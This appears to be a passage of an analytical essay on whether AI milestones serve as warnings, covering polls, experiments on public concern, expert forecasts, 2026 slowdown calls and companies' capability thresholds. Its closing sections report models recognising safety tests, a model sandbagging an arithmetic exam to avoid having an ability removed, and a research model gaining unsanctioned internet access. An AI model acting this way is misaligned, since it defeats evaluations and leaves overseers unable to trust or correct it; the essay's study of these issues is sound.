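He also gives a reason why sceptics will often have a good case. Suppose experts rate ten tasks as equally hard, but each rating is wrong by a random amount. The first task a machine masters will probably be one whose difficulty they overestimated, because it had an easy solution that nobody noticed. This explains much of the AI effect without assuming that critics are prejudiced. Yudkowsky explains Deep Blue's win this way. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, but he accepted that anyone could argue otherwise.

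Yudkowsky's historical examples concern experts who were close to a breakthrough and did not know it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very sure AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers: unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas.

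The examples show that an expert's estimate of how far off an advance is can be badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" when the right answer was fifty years, and nobody has counted how many such estimates were right and how many were wrong.

### Whether people need an alarm

Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm rang along with the smoke. The person alone got up to investigate, but the one surrounded by actors stayed put. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester were in the restaurant, where customers had been unusually reluctant to leave their meals.

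Grace thinks people usually respond to danger without an alarm. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment. Fear of looking silly slows this response but does not stop it. She points out that worry about climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons did not become acceptable at a single moment. She also suggests an alarm can help a cautious person by giving them something objective to point to. A public test score could do the same for an engineer who wants to raise a concern without relying on personal judgment.

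Events since 2017 support parts of both arguments. Machines have mastered chess, Go and the imitation game, and *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that few people took any of these as a sign that AGI was imminent. It also suggests that an olympiad gold medal could have been an alarm if people had widely agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. There was no such agreement, and the 2025 medals did not act as an alarm. Even with the Riemann proof, which Yudkowsky had named as his canary, people immediately split between his reading and the one about wedding planning.

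But Yudkowsky also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep ridiculing fears of extinction until the end. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did this without any agreed sign that AGI was near, which fits Grace's account better. Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that the three companies kept building more powerful models.

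### Broad concern, low priority

In a September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was moving too fast and 8% said it was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share saying too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The poll was run by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

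Survey answers look very different when the question doesn't mention AI. Each month the polling company Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. About 0.6% named computers or technology in 2025. The share was below 0.5% in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when it reached 1% (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 11% named the cost of living.

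These results are compatible, because someone can sincerely want AI under human control and still not think of it when a pollster asks about the country's problems. Polls that ask about AI directly are a good guide to which rules voters would accept, but polls that ask about the country's problems are a better guide to whether they would demand any rules.

Public concern about AI has not risen steadily with its achievements. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, before levelling off at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Over those last two years, models went from failing nearly all of FrontierMath to winning olympiad gold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public's average rating of AI's likely effect by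 2040 rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while the rise among superforecasters was 0.39. These ratings measure the expected size of the effect, though, and a person can expect a large effect and welcome it.

Workers' fear for their own jobs has risen more. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried in 2026 that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. They may be responding to what AI does at work, which most people notice more than a score on a mathematics benchmark.

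### Before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) is the closest thing to a test of a milestone's effect. It reports surveys of 524 local elected US officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
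| Republicans who agreed | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agreed | 75% | 84% |
| AI's effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Each survey included about 500 people, so random sampling would seldom produce a gap of more than six points. The 18-point rise in support for regulation is therefore real unless the two surveys reached different kinds of officials. Hatz and colleagues expect AI to advance in sudden jumps and think support for regulation will probably jump with it.

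Pew's figures suggest more caution. Public concern jumped once, in the same period, and then stopped rising while models kept improving. ChatGPT was also unusual because it became famous as a free product that any official could try, not by passing a test. GPT-4 and its bar exam score arrived four months later, in the same month as an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of headlines in which newspaper coverage of AI became more frequent and more negative after ChatGPT's release, especially in regional papers. Two surveys a year apart cannot separate the effects of the product, the exam score, the warnings and the headlines.

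### Experiments on concern

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups, which helps isolate the effect of what each group read. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then said how worried they were about losing jobs to automation and whether they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

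According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group that read the 2060 forecast was significantly more worried than the group that read nothing. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable. The abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) adds that the three forecasts together raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for any policy.

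The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a true difference of five percentage points in a yes-or-no answer could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also measured worry about jobs, not catastrophe. Most importantly, participants read a prediction about AI rather than news of something it had done. People who are unmoved by an expert's predicted date might still react to an actual achievement.

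Arguments seem to change people's views more than dates do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued at Harvard that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

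Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience started at around 50%, compared with 5% for the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey, partly because they had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond that evening.

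Evidence for the opposite worry, that alarming messages wear people out, comes mainly from other dangers. In a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms. A typical increase in that rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths. AI had a possible false alarm in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics of AI warnings have brought up the episode ever since.

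A related fear is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi at the University of Zurich tested this in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. However, participants read only a few headlines in one sitting, so the experiments cannot show how ten years of such headlines would affect people.

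None of these experiments showed people a milestone. Researchers could easily test the effect of one directly by telling one group about the olympiad gold or the Riemann proof, telling another about an achievement unrelated to AI, and asking both about AI's risks a day later and again after three months. Many Americans had probably not heard of either result, so the comparison would be informative.

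### Experts who said beforehand what would worry them

The best evidence about experts comes from a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

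Small annual risks add up, so a fivefold rise matters. The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year.

Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched the expert teams. The specialists' earlier answers implied that they should have raised their estimates immediately.

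Experts could also reasonably decline to raise their risk estimates. Someone who expects AI to reach the threshold in 2032 may also expect cheaper laboratory equipment and more capable AI agents by then, which would account for part of the extra risk. On learning that o3 passed in 2025, they might conclude that the test was easier than it looked. This is the selection effect in Yudkowsky's argument, and it means that a conditional forecast only loosely commits an expert to a view unless the question also fixes the date. Even so, the study made the disagreement much more precise. It also identified measures governments could take. The specialists thought that mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, together with safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

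Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any person, at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He published this a week before the Riemann proof, so he was responding to a series of earlier results.

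Patel's inference depends on gains in mathematics carrying over to AI research, where the evidence so far is much weaker. Two weeks later he hosted a debate in which Ege Erdil, who had seen the same results and the Riemann proof, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A series of milestones can therefore change an attentive person's mind, but Patel and Erdil still disagreed.

### What came before the calls to slow down

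The main calls to slow AI development in 2026 came before the most famous mathematical results. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. The local smoothing and Riemann proofs came in October and November.

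The signatories may have had earlier milestones in mind, such as the jump on FrontierMath. But the letter was about AI's growing role in building AI, a trend with no single arrival date. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would gain an advantage. A new benchmark score does little to settle that argument, because people can see a more capable American model both as a reason to slow down and as a lead worth protecting.

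OpenAI's two training pauses had more specific triggers. On 18 August Axios reported that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks. OpenAI published its disclosure about its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold the same month, and the title's reference to pacing development suggests a connection. In the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

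GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 also came out in September. OpenAI advertised the score, but it stopped because of a breach of its controls and a warning under its rules. It is also much less obvious what a company should change when its model does well at puzzle games than after an incident. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

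### Thresholds with consequences agreed beforehand

Capability thresholds are meant to work like a fire alarm, which is installed in advance and whose meaning everyone in the building has been told. A company decides beforehand how to test for a dangerous ability and what precautions it will take if a model reaches the threshold. Its staff can then follow the plan even if they disagree about AGI.

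OpenAI's first rules of this kind, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, covered four risks and rated each as low, medium, high or critical. The company would not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, and would not develop one further if it still rated critical. For weapons, a model rated high if it could give meaningfully better help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, in creating a threat. Epoch AI compared the AI Digest participants' forecasts for 2025 with what happened:

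| Risk | Rating at the end of 2024 | Median forecast chance of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | 30% | Rose |
| Persuading people | Medium | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low | 65% | Rose |

The participants underestimated the weapons risk mostly because they doubted that a model could help beginners much. OpenAI first treated a model as high in this category in July 2025, with a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. It said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution two months earlier with Claude Opus 4, turning on stronger security and stricter filters because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons.

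Both companies therefore acted on inconclusive evidence, which is to the credit of their rules. But the case also shows that a threshold can do little to settle disagreement about the evidence. When Anthropic rewrote its rules in February 2026, it explained that models had approached its thresholds without clearly passing them, and that this uncertainty made it hard to persuade anybody outside the company to act. Yudkowsky had predicted that the evidence would always be arguable, and in this case even the people who designed the thresholds found it so.

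The companies have also changed their rules repeatedly:

- **OpenAI, April 2025.** Besides dropping persuasion, it kept only the two upper ratings. The remaining categories were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.
- **Google DeepMind, September 2025.** It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion.
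- **Anthropic, February 2026.** It gave up its 2023 promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind. It would now delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it believed that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.
- **OpenAI, November 2026.** It introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe for a particular use. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

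A safety case requires someone to make a good argument that a model is safe before it goes ahead, whereas a threshold allows the model to go ahead unless tests show it is dangerous.

Some of these changes may be improvements, since companies learn which tests work by using them. But a company that would lose money by stopping also writes the threshold, usually runs the test, and can revise the rule when a model gets close. As with objections to the Turing test, timing helps separate fair changes from excuses. A company that relaxes a threshold before any model approaches it deserves more trust than one that does so afterwards, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 revisions both came after.

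Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would take some of these decisions away from the companies. He proposes outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

### Models that recognise tests

Every threshold depends on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models and people records from both tests and real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. People scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

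Models have since become much more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

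Safety tests can provide much weaker evidence when a model can detect them. Suppose a safe model always behaves well, while an unsafe one behaves well whenever it detects a test and half the time otherwise. If the unsafe model never detects tests, it passes each one 50% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of safety, and ten independent passes multiply the odds of safety by 1,024. If it detects 96% of tests, it passes each one 98% of the time, and ten passes multiply the odds by only about 1.2.

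Real models need not be like this. A model that wonders whether it is in a test may behave the same way regardless, and the 96% figure measures only how often the model wonders. But when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of suspicion in autumn 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, so the suspicion was affecting its behaviour at least a little.

A model could also stay below the threshold by holding back on a test of dangerous ability. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic exam. In one version, the model came across a document saying that its developers would remove its arithmetic ability if it scored above 50%. It answered 99% of the questions correctly when it had a reason to do well, and 34% when it had read that document.
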